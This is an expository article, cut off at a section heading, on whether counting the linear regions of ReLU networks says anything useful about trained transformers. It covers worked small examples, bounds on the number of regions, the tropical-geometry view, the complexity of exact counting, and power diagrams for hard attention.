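# Whether counting linear regions tells us anything useful about trained transformers

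## Linear regions and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a function with weights and biases that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. One of its most common building blocks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs divides its input space into finitely many pieces, called linear regions, and computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each. Theorists have treated the number of regions as a standard measure of a network's expressive power since 2014, as Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman note in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), on the intuition that a function with more pieces can solve more complicated problems.

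Most of this theory concerns plain feedforward ReLU networks. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, contain layers of that kind, but also several parts that are not piecewise linear. Whether region counts help us understand a trained transformer therefore depends first on what a region is and which parts of a transformer have such regions.

### A neuron as a cut through input space

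A ReLU neuron with weight vector w and bias b takes an input vector x, computes the pre-activation w·x + b, and outputs max(0, w·x + b). The inputs whose pre-activation is zero form a hyperplane (a line if the input has two coordinates), which is the neuron's region boundary. On one side of it the neuron is on and outputs its pre-activation, and on the other it is off and outputs zero. The weights set the boundary's direction, and given the weights, the bias sets its position.

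A whole network's activation pattern for an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) call this list a spline code in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*.

A small case is easy to work by hand. Take an input with two coordinates, x and y, and three hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, y), h₃ = max(0, x + y − 1)

Let the network's output be f = h₁ + 2h₂ − 3h₃. Three neurons with two states each could have 2³ = 8 activation patterns, but only seven occur. The missing pattern has the third neuron on and the other two off, which would require x and y to both be zero or negative and still add up to more than 1.

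| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 |
| on | off | off | x |
| off | on | off | 2y |
| on | on | off | x + 2y |
| on | off | on | −2x − 3y + 3 |
| off | on | on | −3x − y + 3 |
| on | on | on | −2x − y + 3 |

The picture gives the same count. The first two lines cut the plane into four quadrants. The third line crosses each of them once, and the two crossing points divide it into three stretches. Each stretch splits one quadrant in two, which brings the total to seven regions. The third line misses the remaining quadrant, which is why one pattern is missing. Su and Liu (2026) also use three neurons in the plane as their first example in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*. Any three lines in general position give seven regions, a special case of a counting formula in the next section.

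In the triangle where x and y are positive and x + y is below 1, neurons 1 and 2 are on and f = x + 2y. Across the line x + y = 1, the third neuron switches on and f = x + 2y − 3(x + y − 1) = −2x − y + 3. Both formulas give 1 + y on the line itself, so the function is continuous there, but its gradient jumps from (1, 2) to (−2, −1). The difference, (−3, −3), is the third neuron's weight vector (1, 1) multiplied by its output weight −3. Other neurons' boundaries work the same way. This is a weakness of counting regions, because a boundary where the gradient changes by a thousandth adds as much to the total as one where it reverses.

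### Activation regions and linear regions

An activation region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Finitely many linear inequalities define it, so it is always convex, and some papers call it a polytope. A linear region is a maximal connected piece of input space on which the network computes a single affine function. The two coincide in the example because all seven formulas in the table differ, but they can differ in other networks. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, complain that much of the literature ignores the difference.

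The simplest way to make the two counts differ is to change the third neuron's output weight from −3 to 0. The neuron still switches on and off, so the seven activation regions remain, but f is now h₁ + 2h₂ and has only the four quadrants as linear regions. Any small change to the zero weight brings the creases back.

A more robust case arises in deeper networks when a whole layer is off. For example, the same three neurons can feed a second layer whose only neuron, g = max(0, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2), is the output. Wherever h₁ + h₂ + h₃ is below 2, the second layer is off and the output is zero. That area overlaps all seven of the first layer's regions, so seven activation regions merge into one linear region. Outside it, five more activation regions each have their own affine function. The network has twelve activation regions and six linear regions, and small changes to the weights do not alter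 either number.

The same network illustrates how depth changes the geometry. The boundary of g follows x = 2 upward to (2, −1), where it bends, and it bends again at (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and (−1, 2). Each bend lies on the boundary of a first-layer neuron. Hanin and Rolnick call such sets bent hyperplanes. A later neuron's boundary is flat inside each region of the earlier layers and can bend only where it meets an earlier boundary.

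Linear regions, unlike activation regions, can also be non-convex. Stargalla and colleagues give a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has three linear regions, and the largest, where the output is −y, fills more than half the plane and has a reflex corner. The network has seven activation patterns, two of which occur only along half-lines. It can be said to have seven, five, four or three regions, depending on whether one counts those half-lines, requires pieces to be convex or merges pieces with the same function. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use and traced several small errors in published work to confusion between them. Here, a linear region is what they call an open connected region.

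For most purposes, the difference between the number of linear regions and the number of activation regions is modest. Hanin and Rolnick prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions and that, for generic weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions. Researchers therefore often count activation patterns, which are easier to compute, and report the result as the number of linear regions.

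A complete description of a network's linear regions, with the affine map on each, fully specifies the function and can be extremely informative. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that any ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of weight settings, each of which can be recovered from the function alone, up to reordering and rescaling neurons. Counting the regions reduces this description to one number. We don't yet know whether that number, or another summary such as the density of region boundaries near the data, contains any useful information about the function.

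### The parts of a transformer, and where piecewise linearity fails

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each one a vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the computation that follows in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

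A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers, which work on each position separately. Each attention head uses linear maps to compute a query qᵢ from the vector at position i, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from the vector at every position j that position i can draw on. The head scores each pair by the product qᵢ·kⱼ, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, averages the values with those weights, and applies one more linear map to the result. In the original transformer, the MLP was a ReLU network with one hidden layer, like the three-neuron example but larger and with a vector as output. Adding its output to the stream keeps the result piecewise linear. Normalization between these layers rescales the stream before the next layer takes it as input.

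The regions of an MLP block therefore divide up the space of residual stream vectors, not the discrete set of possible texts. A region that no text reaches has no effect on the model's behavior.

Several parts of a transformer are not piecewise linear. One is softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. The weight on position j is exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all positions, usually after scaling the scores. The exponential function is not linear on any interval, so the weights change smoothly with the query, with no boundaries between separate formulas. The attention head also multiplies these weights by values that depend on the input.

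Normalization fails to be piecewise linear for a different reason. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The subtraction is linear, but the division is not, because the divisor depends on the input. RMSNorm gives the same result for h and any positive multiple of h. If an affine function Ah + b did the same on some patch of space, Ah would be 0 everywhere in the patch, so A would be zero and the function constant. In two or more dimensions, RMSNorm is not constant on any patch, so it has no linear regions.

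The MLP block has also changed, from ReLU in the original transformer to GELU in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then to SwiGLU (*Ghost in the Kernel*, 2026). GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It approaches ReLU far from zero but is not exactly linear on any interval. It is also smooth, so a GELU network has no boundaries between linear regions to count.

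SwiGLU departs further from piecewise linearity. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, defines a hidden unit as the product of two linear functions of the input, w·x and v·x, where w·x, the gate, first passes through Swish, the function z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Where w·x is strongly positive, Swish changes it very little, so the unit computes roughly (w·x)(v·x), which is quadratic. Replacing Swish with ReLU gives ReGLU, which has an exact boundary at w·x = 0 but is still quadratic on one side of it. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU is the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models, including Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. The main alternatives are not piecewise linear either. Gemma 3 uses an approximate GELU, and the Nemotron-3 architecture, which *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts, uses the square of ReLU.

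Shazeer's experiment raises the question of how much region boundaries matter to performance. He trained encoder-decoder transformers of equal size to fill in missing stretches of text, changing only the MLP block. On held-out text, the ReLU version reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 (lower is better), SwiGLU 1.636 and ReGLU 1.645. A bilinear block, which multiplies two linear functions with no activation function, reached 1.648, better than ReLU, even though it has no on and off states and hence no region boundaries. These figures come from single full-length runs, but shorter repeated runs varied by about 0.01 or less, well under the gap between ReLU and bilinear. The bilinear block is still nonlinear, so the result shows only that on-off switching was dispensable, not nonlinearity in general, and only in one model of modest size.

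### Three workarounds

The simplest workaround for smooth activations is to count a neuron as on when its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. Black and colleagues expect their account to extend to GELU and Swish in a similar way, through what they call "soft" polytopes. The resulting cells can be counted, but the function is no longer affine inside them. Far from the boundary, the on-off labels are nearly exact. GELU outputs 99.9% of its input at a pre-activation of 3 and about 0.1% at −3. Near the boundary, inputs in different cells can get almost the same treatment, since GELU outputs 54% of its input at 0.1 and 46% at −0.1. For SwiGLU, the sign of the gate also leaves out the second factor, the linear term that the gate multiplies.

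Interpretability researchers more often hold fixed the parts that are not piecewise linear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) run a model on a prompt, record its attention weights and normalization denominators, and treat them as constants. Attention and normalization then become linear, so a transformer with ReLU blocks becomes piecewise linear, with linear regions in the exact sense. Ameisen and colleagues also replace the MLP blocks with a more interpretable substitute.

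The resulting description matches the model on that prompt but becomes less accurate as the input changes. It also doesn't explain why attention moved information from one position to another. In one of their examples, the model completes the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" as NDAG, but the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output in their graph. They hypothesize that the word acts mainly through the attention weights, which the method holds constant. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later developed a way to explain those weights.

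*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to SwiGLU by holding the output of Swish at its value for one input, which leaves a linear function of the other factor. The resulting map is only guaranteed to match the unit at that input. For example, if a unit computes x² for positive x, fixing the gate at x = 3 turns it into 3x, which correctly gives 9 at that point. At x = 4, it gives 12 instead of 16, and its slope is 3 while the true slope there is 8. A ReLU network has one affine map for each region, but SwiGLU has a different map for each input, so there is no finite number of maps to count.

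The third workaround replaces softmax by its hard-attention limit, in which each query puts all its weight on the highest-scoring key. If the keys are fixed, the boundary between two winning keys is a hyperplane where their scores are equal, so the queries fall into convex cells and the head outputs a constant value vector on each. A later section gives theorems that this makes possible. The limit leaves out the blending that real attention does. For scores of 2 and 1, unscaled softmax assigns weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while the limit assigns 1 and 0. The flat boundaries also depend on fixing the keys. In a real transformer, queries and keys both come from the same text, and Su and Liu point out that the boundaries are then generally quadratic in the input. Their exact model, unlike Llama or Qwen, excludes normalization and assumes ReLU in the MLP blocks.

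### What region structure would have to predict

The practical test of counting linear regions is whether it helps us understand generalization, adversarial examples and interpretable units in trained networks. Generalization is how well a network performs on data it was not trained on. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. An interpretable unit is a part of a network's internal computation, such as a neuron or a set of activation vectors, that corresponds to one thing a person can name. Individual neurons often don't fit this definition. Black and colleagues show a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and they propose groups of activation regions as better units.

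A correlation between region structure and generalization, adversarial vulnerability or interpretable units would not be enough to make the regions useful. Larger networks tend to have more regions, and Hanin and Rolnick found that in small ReLU networks the count on a two-dimensional slice stays close to half the square of the number of neurons and changes little during training. A count that only reflects network size adds nothing to the neuron count. Gradient size is another simple predictor, since steep functions are sensitive to small changes in the input whether or not a boundary lies nearby. To establish that regions are useful, the evidence in the following sections therefore has to show that region structure predicts these properties better than simpler quantities such as neuron count or gradient size.

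## The largest number of regions a feedforward network can have

For a network with one hidden layer, the largest possible number of regions follows from a theorem about hyperplanes that Thomas Zaslavsky published in 1975. Deeper networks can have far more regions, and for most of them mathematicians know only lower and upper bounds on the maximum.

### One hidden layer

Every neuron in a single hidden layer contributes one hyperplane, its region boundary. Zaslavsky's formula gives the largest number of pieces into which m hyperplanes can divide a d-dimensional space:

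R(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

Here C(m, i), "m choose i", is the number of ways to pick i things out of m. The hyperplanes produce the maximum number of regions if and only if they are in general position, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues note in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). General position means that no hyperplanes happen to be parallel and that the number meeting at any point is at most the dimension of the space. Random weights almost surely put the hyperplanes in general position.

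The formula follows from adding the hyperplanes one at a time. The last hyperplane is a space of d − 1 dimensions, so the other m − 1 cut it into R(m − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1). Sums of binomial coefficients obey the same rule because of Pascal's triangle. For three lines in the plane, the formula gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as in the earlier example. If a layer has no more neurons than inputs, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ᵐ, so every on-off pattern occurs.

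GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each MLP block. The blocks use GELU, but a ReLU block of the same size in general position would have R(3072, 768) regions, or about 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸. Only about one in 10¹⁷⁶ of the 2³⁰⁷² (about 10⁹²⁵) conceivable activation patterns would therefore occur. The number of regions is still far more than any model could use, because each token sends one vector through the block, so a model that had processed 10²⁰ tokens would have visited at most 10²⁰ regions.

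By Zaslavsky's theorem, a one-layer network in general position has exactly R(m, d) activation regions, whatever its weights are. If each neuron also has a nonzero output weight, the gradient jumps at every boundary, so the number of linear regions is the same. Training moves the hyperplanes and changes the shape of each region and the affine map on it, but it doesn't change the number of regions except through an exact coincidence, such as two parallel weight vectors or a neuron whose weights have all gone to zero. We therefore can't learn anything about training from the global count for one MLP block.

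Suppose the third boundary in the three-neuron example is the line x + y = c instead of x + y = 1. When c = 0, all three lines pass through the origin and divide the plane into six regions. Any other value of c gives seven. When c = 0.001, one of the seven is a triangle with an area of 0.0000005, which adds as much to the count as each region that stretches to infinity.

Training can change the count if it covers only the vectors that reach the block. GPT-2 normalizes each vector before the MLP block, which confines the block's inputs to a curved surface of lower dimension. The number of regions that this surface crosses depends on where the hyperplanes lie, and training can move them.

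A one-layer convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image. This sharing of weights usually keeps the hyperplanes out of general position, so the maximum is smaller than R(m, d). *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact maximum for one such layer and proves that the average count over random weights equals it, so almost every setting of the weights attains the maximum, as in a one-layer fully connected network.

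*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) points out that the analytical bounds for deeper networks have a similar limitation, since any two networks with the same layer sizes get the same bound. It also suggests taking the base-2 logarithm of the count, which is easier to read and equals the number of neurons that would produce as many regions if every on-off pattern occurred. For the GPT-2-sized block, the logarithm is about 2,487, out of a possible 3,072.

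### How depth multiplies regions

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gives the simplest example of what depth can do. It starts from a function that three ReLU neurons can compute:

f(x) = max(0, 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½))

The graph of f is a single tooth: it rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is 0 everywhere else. Applying f to its own output gives two teeth. As x goes from 0 to ½, f(x) rises from 0 to 1, so f(f(x)) traces a complete tooth. As x goes from ½ to 1, f(x) falls from 1 to 0, and f(f(x)) traces a second tooth. For example, f(f(x)) = 0.8 when x is 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8. Each further application of f doubles the number of teeth.

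According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), a network can compute a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth using only 3n + 4 neurons. With n = 10, 34 neurons give 1,024 teeth, or 2,048 sloping pieces. A network with one input and one hidden layer has at most one more region than it has neurons, so it would need 2,049 neurons to compute the same function.

Adding layers can create more regions than adding neurons to a layer because extra layers compose functions, while extra neurons in the same layer add them together. If one piecewise linear function of a single variable has k pieces and another has l, their sum has at most k + l, because it can change slope only where one of them does. Applying one function to the output of the other can give kl pieces, because each piece of the inner function can cover every piece of the outer one.

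Telgarsky applies this to classification error. The task is to label 2ᵏ evenly spaced points on a line whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A network with 2k layers of two neurons each can label all of them correctly. For k = 23, 92 neurons can correctly label about 8.4 million points. Any network with two layers of at most 512 neurons each gets at least a sixth of those points wrong, because its output has too few linear pieces to cross the threshold between the labels often enough.

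The sawtooth needs few neurons, but it is very steep: its slope doubles with each application of f and reaches 2ᵏ after k of them. Telgarsky warned that an analysis based on steepness could erase the advantage of depth, and *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves a version of this. It measures a function by the size of the weights needed to represent it, and finds that for k applications this size is at least (2ᵏ − 1) × 2ᵏ at any depth, which is about a million for k = 10. By that measure, depth brings little or no benefit. The sawtooth is therefore simple if we count neurons but complex if we measure the size of the weights, which a region count does not reflect.

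Montúfar and colleagues extend the construction to many inputs by treating each layer as a way of folding space. For one coordinate x, they use p neurons to compute a zigzag:

max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2) − …

Between x = 0 and x = p, this function goes back and forth between 0 and 1 a total of p times, like a strip of paper folded into p layers. For d inputs, the construction divides a layer's n neurons into d groups of p = ⌊n/d⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and each group folds one coordinate. The layer then maps pᵈ separate cubes of input space onto the same unit cube. Whatever the later layers compute on that cube appears pᵈ times in the original space. The last hidden layer does no folding and cuts the cube with hyperplanes in general position. A network with L hidden layers of n neurons, where n is at least d, can therefore have at least

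⌊n/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) × R(n, d)

linear regions. If the widths differ, each layer except the last contributes a factor based on its own width. For a fixed number of inputs this grows exponentially with depth, whereas a single layer with the same total of Ln neurons has a maximum that grows only like (Ln)ᵈ. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) works through the case of one input, where the zigzag alone gives nᴸ regions.

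A crude upper bound on the number of regions is 2 to the power of the number of neurons, since each region has its own activation pattern. Applying Zaslavsky's formula layer by layer gives a tighter bound. Inside each region of the earlier layers, a new layer's boundaries are flat, so its n neurons can split that region into at most R(n, d) parts. L such layers can therefore produce at most R(n, d)ᴸ regions.

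Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, tighten this by keeping track of neurons that are off. If only three neurons in a layer are on throughout some region, the layer's output there varies in at most three dimensions, and no later layer can restore the dimensions that it has lost. With two hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ neurons, the resulting bound is the sum of

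C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂)

over all j₁ up to the smaller of d and n₁, and all j₂ up to the smallest of d, n₂ and n₁ − j₁. The last limit is the new one, and j₁ stands for the number of first-layer neurons that are off. Each further layer adds a factor of the same kind, with an index that can't exceed the number of neurons left on in any earlier layer. A narrow layer near the input therefore lowers the bound more than a narrow layer near the output. A first layer with a single neuron is the extreme case, because it makes the boundaries of all later neurons parallel to one another.

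The same bound shows that depth does not always increase the maximum. With four inputs, two layers of two neurons can have at most 11 regions, but one layer of four neurons can have 16. Serra and colleagues prove that a single layer has the larger maximum whenever the number of inputs is at least the total number of neurons. They also raise the lower bound, replacing ⌊n/d⌋ with ⌊n/d⌋ + 1 for layers with at least 3d neurons. For one input and layers of at least three neurons, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the exact maximum is the product of (width + 1) over the layers. Three layers of eight neurons can have 729 regions, compared with 25 for one layer of 24.

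Applying the best of these bounds to a small network and to one with GPT-2 small's dimensions gives the following ranges.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Maximum is at least | Maximum is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one of 24 neurons | 301 | 301 |
| 2 | three of 8 neurons | 23,125 | 50,653 |
| 768 | one of 6,144 neurons | about 10¹⁰⁰⁴ | about 10¹⁰⁰⁴ |
| 768 | two of 3,072 neurons | about 10¹²⁸⁵ | about 10¹⁴⁹⁷ |

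With more than one layer, weights in general position no longer fix the number of regions. The two-layer network from the earlier example, whose second layer computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2), has twelve activation regions. If the −2 becomes +1, the second-layer neuron is on everywhere and the network has seven. Small changes to the weights alter neither figure. A network whose weights are all zero has one region. The region count of a deep network could therefore change during training, although the maximum over all possible weights cannot.

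The maximum is also a poor guide to how many regions a network will have in practice. Montúfar and colleagues observe that regions remain after sufficiently small changes to the weights, so random weights have a nonzero chance, though perhaps a very small one, of reaching their lower bound on the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick show that slight noise in the weights destroys most of Telgarsky's sawtooth. In *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) report that random networks with one input average about one region per neuron as their layers widen.

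### Networks as tropical polynomials

Tropical geometry gives another way to derive these bounds. It is a branch of algebraic geometry in which "adding" two numbers means taking the larger one and "multiplying" them means adding them. Under these rules, a polynomial becomes a maximum of finitely many affine functions, such as max(0, x, 2y, x + 2y). A ReLU neuron, max(0, w·x + b), is about the simplest case, since it is the maximum of only two affine functions.

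A tropical polynomial is always convex, and most networks are not, so one tropical polynomial is not enough to describe a network. Two are. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that every ReLU network is the difference F − G of two tropical polynomials, and that some ReLU network computes every such difference. The proof that networks have this form goes layer by layer:

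1. Suppose that the outputs of one layer already have the form F − G. The input itself does, with F = x and G = 0.
2. The next layer computes the pre-activations A(F − G) + b. Write the weight matrix A as A₊ − A₋, where neither part has negative entries.
3. The pre-activations are then H − G′, with H = A₊F + A₋G + b and G′ = A₊G + A₋F. Both are sums of tropical polynomials with nonnegative weights, so both are tropical polynomials.
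4. The ReLU gives max(0, H − G′) = max(H, G′) − G′, which is again a difference of two tropical polynomials.

Zhang and colleagues assume whole-number weights. This loses little generality, because one can approximate real weights by fractions and then multiply out the denominators. *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (2024) states the equivalence for real weights.

This rewriting makes each linear region correspond to a corner of a polytope. Each affine function a·x + c in a tropical polynomial can be plotted as a point, with the slopes a as horizontal coordinates and the constant c as the height. The convex hull of these points is the polynomial's Newton polytope (strictly, its extended Newton polytope, because of the extra coordinate for the constant). At a given input x, the affine function with the largest value is the one whose point lies farthest in the direction (x, 1).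 That direction always points upward, so this point is a corner on the upper side of the polytope. Each upper corner gives the largest value for some set of inputs, and that set is one linear region. Functions whose points lie below the upper surface never have the largest value.

The three-neuron network f = h₁ + 2h₂ − 3h₃ is small enough to work through by hand. The neurons with positive output weights give F = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, y) = max(0, x, 2y, x + 2y). The third neuron gives G = max(0, 3x + 3y − 3). F − G is affine wherever F and G both are, and the areas where both are affine are the regions of F + G. Adding two tropical polynomials adds each point of one polytope to each point of the other. F contributes the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 0), while G contributes (0, 0, 0) and (3, 3, −3). The sum has eight points, which are F's four and the same four shifted by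 (3, 3, −3).

Seven of the eight points are upper corners. The exception, (3, 3, −3), lies below the upper surface, which has height −2 there. This point corresponds to the third neuron being on while the other two are off, the one activation pattern that never occurs.

Each neuron contributes a line segment to this polytope, as *TropNNC* (2024) describes. The segment runs from the origin to the point given by the neuron's weights and bias, multiplied by the size of its output weight. A sum of segments is called a zonotope. With m segments in general position, it has R(m, d) upper corners, so the tropical argument recovers Zaslavsky's formula. Shortening a segment does not remove any corners, so a boundary where the function barely bends counts as much as one where it bends sharply.

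Deeper networks also require the rule that the polytope of max(H, G′) is the convex hull of the union of the polytopes of H and G′. The two-layer example max(0, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2) has no negative weights between its layers, so it is a single tropical polynomial. Its polytope is the convex hull of the origin and the first layer's eight points lowered by 2. Six of these nine points are upper corners, one for each of the network's six linear regions: the origin, (1, 0, −2), (0, 1, −2), (2, 1, −3), (1, 2, −3) and (2, 2, −3). The origin corresponds to the whole area where the output is zero.

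The tropical view did not improve the bounds. Zhang and colleagues derive the layer-by-layer product of Zaslavsky sums and say that it is no better than the existing bound, and more restrictive because of their assumptions. Their contribution was an exact correspondence between networks and objects that mathematicians already knew how to handle. *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (2024) uses this correspondence to compute the linear regions exactly as unions of polyhedra, TropNNC uses it to compress networks, and other researchers have since applied it to attention.

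### How hard it is to count regions exactly

Bounds on the maximum give little information about how many regions a particular deep network has. Finding that number requires counting them, which Stargalla and colleagues showed in 2025 is very hard in general. The count depends partly on which of the six current definitions of a region one uses.

| Definition | What counts as one region | Best known guarantee for exact counting |
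|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | Polynomial memory |
| Proper activation region | The same, but only if it has the full dimension of the input space | Polynomial memory |
| Convex region | One piece in a division of the space into as few convex pieces as possible, each with one affine function | None |
| Open connected region | A largest connected open set on which the function is affine | Exponential time |
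| Closed connected region | The same with closed sets, which can extend along thin slices of a neighboring region | None |
| Affine region | A largest set on which the function is affine, whether connected or not | Polynomial memory |

The counts never increase from the top of the table to the bottom, so an upper bound on the number of proper activation regions, such as the one from Serra and colleagues, also holds for the four definitions below that one. A method that counts regions in polynomial memory can still take exponential time. For activation regions, the method checks every conceivable on-off pattern one at a time and keeps a running total of those that occur, which needs little memory but exponential time.

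With one hidden layer, exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions. The class #P contains problems such as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula, and computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve its hardest members in polynomial time. Zaslavsky's formula gives the exact count immediately, but it requires general position, which the hard cases violate. One family of hard cases comes from graphs. Each point of the graph has an input coordinate, and each line between points u and v has a neuron that switches at xᵤ = xᵥ. For a triangle, the three neurons have eight possible on/off patterns, but only six occur, one for each ordering of the three coordinates, because the other two would require x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₁ or the reverse. Counting the regions is equivalent to counting the ways to put arrows on the graph's lines without creating a loop, which is a known #P-complete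 problem. A trained MLP block will almost surely not have weights like these, so the formula applies to it despite the hardness result.

Even deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is NP-complete under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by turning a logical formula into a network whose output is nonzero only in small cubes around the assignments that satisfy the formula. If no assignment does, the output is zero everywhere and the network has one region. A fast test for a second region would therefore also be a fast test for whether a formula can be satisfied, and researchers generally believe no such test exists. The same argument shows that deciding whether two such networks compute the same function is coNP-complete, so a fast test for that is equally unlikely.

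Approximating the number of regions is also hard for networks with three or more hidden layers. Stargalla and colleagues build a network with n inputs that has either one region or at least 2ⁿ + 1, depending on whether a Boolean formula can be satisfied. An algorithm that always got within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 of the true number would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied. It is still unknown whether a good approximation is possible for networks with one hidden layer.

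They had also shown that, for two or more hidden layers, no algorithm could count regions in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ time, which grows more slowly than every exponential function of the input dimension, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this hypothesis, which was that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, so the result has lost its support. The NP- and #P-hardness results still stand because they do not depend on the hypothesis. The refutation also does not make counting easier in practice. OpenAI published a refutation in the same month, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that its algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

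These results all concern the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that counting may be easier for trained networks because they seem to have fewer regions. Serra and colleagues showed that exact counting is possible for very small trained networks. They gave each neuron a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, wrote the network as linear constraints on these variables, and used an optimization program to list every combination that some input produces. They did this for networks they had trained to recognize handwritten digits. Each had 22 hidden neurons, about 0.7% of the number in one GPT-2 small MLP block.

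Serra and Ramalingam later estimated the number of regions instead of listing every activation pattern. Their method adds random constraints, each requiring the number of active neurons in a random subset to have a particular parity (odd or even). Each constraint removes about half of the remaining patterns, so if some pattern usually survives r constraints, the network probably has at least about 2ʳ regions. The estimate was considerably faster than exact counting and gave similar orders of magnitude. Unlike the analytical bounds, it can differ between two networks with the same layer sizes.

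## The largest number of regions a transformer can have

The theorems for counting the regions of ReLU layers also apply to those in a transformer, but attention needs a separate theorem. Su and Liu prove one for the hard-attention limit with fixed keys, where the only input is the residual stream vector x at one token position. They ask how many regions the space of these vectors can be divided into, given N tokens, H attention heads, a residual stream of d dimensions and L layers.

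### One head

A key k gives a query q the score q·k. Expanding a square gives

|q − k|² − |k|² = |q|² − 2q·k

and since |q|² is the same for every key, the highest-scoring key is the one with the smallest value of |q − k|² − |k|². Geometers call the resulting division of space a power diagram, or Laguerre-Voronoi diagram. In an ordinary Voronoi diagram, every point belongs to the nearest of a set of sites. A power diagram first subtracts a weight from each squared distance. Here the weight is the key's squared length, so long keys have an advantage.

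Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (3, 0). The ordinary Voronoi boundary between them is the line x = 2. Attention scores a query (x, y) by its dot product with each key, which gives x and 3x, so its boundary is the line x = 0. A query at (1, 0) therefore goes to the second key, even though it equals the first. A third key at (2, 0) would never have the highest score, because 2x is never larger than both x and 3x.

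One head therefore has at most N cells. It may have fewer, because a key gets a cell only if it is a corner of the convex hull of all the keys. Su and Liu add that if all keys have the same length, as they do when a model normalizes them, the power diagram becomes an ordinary Voronoi diagram. The keys then lie on a sphere, so every distinct key is a corner and has a cell.

A cruder count would draw a hyperplane wherever the scores of two keys tie. For the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), that gives three lines through the origin and six sectors, one for each ranking of the three scores. But a cell depends only on which key scores highest, so there are three cells. The extra boundaries separate inputs that have the same highest-scoring key and differ only in which key comes second. Su and Liu call the extra regions ghost regions and leave them out.

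Within a cell, the head adds a constant vector to the stream. Neighboring cells have the same slope but different constants, so the output jumps at the boundary, whereas a ReLU network's output is continuous. Su and Liu's total combines both kinds of boundary.

### Several heads

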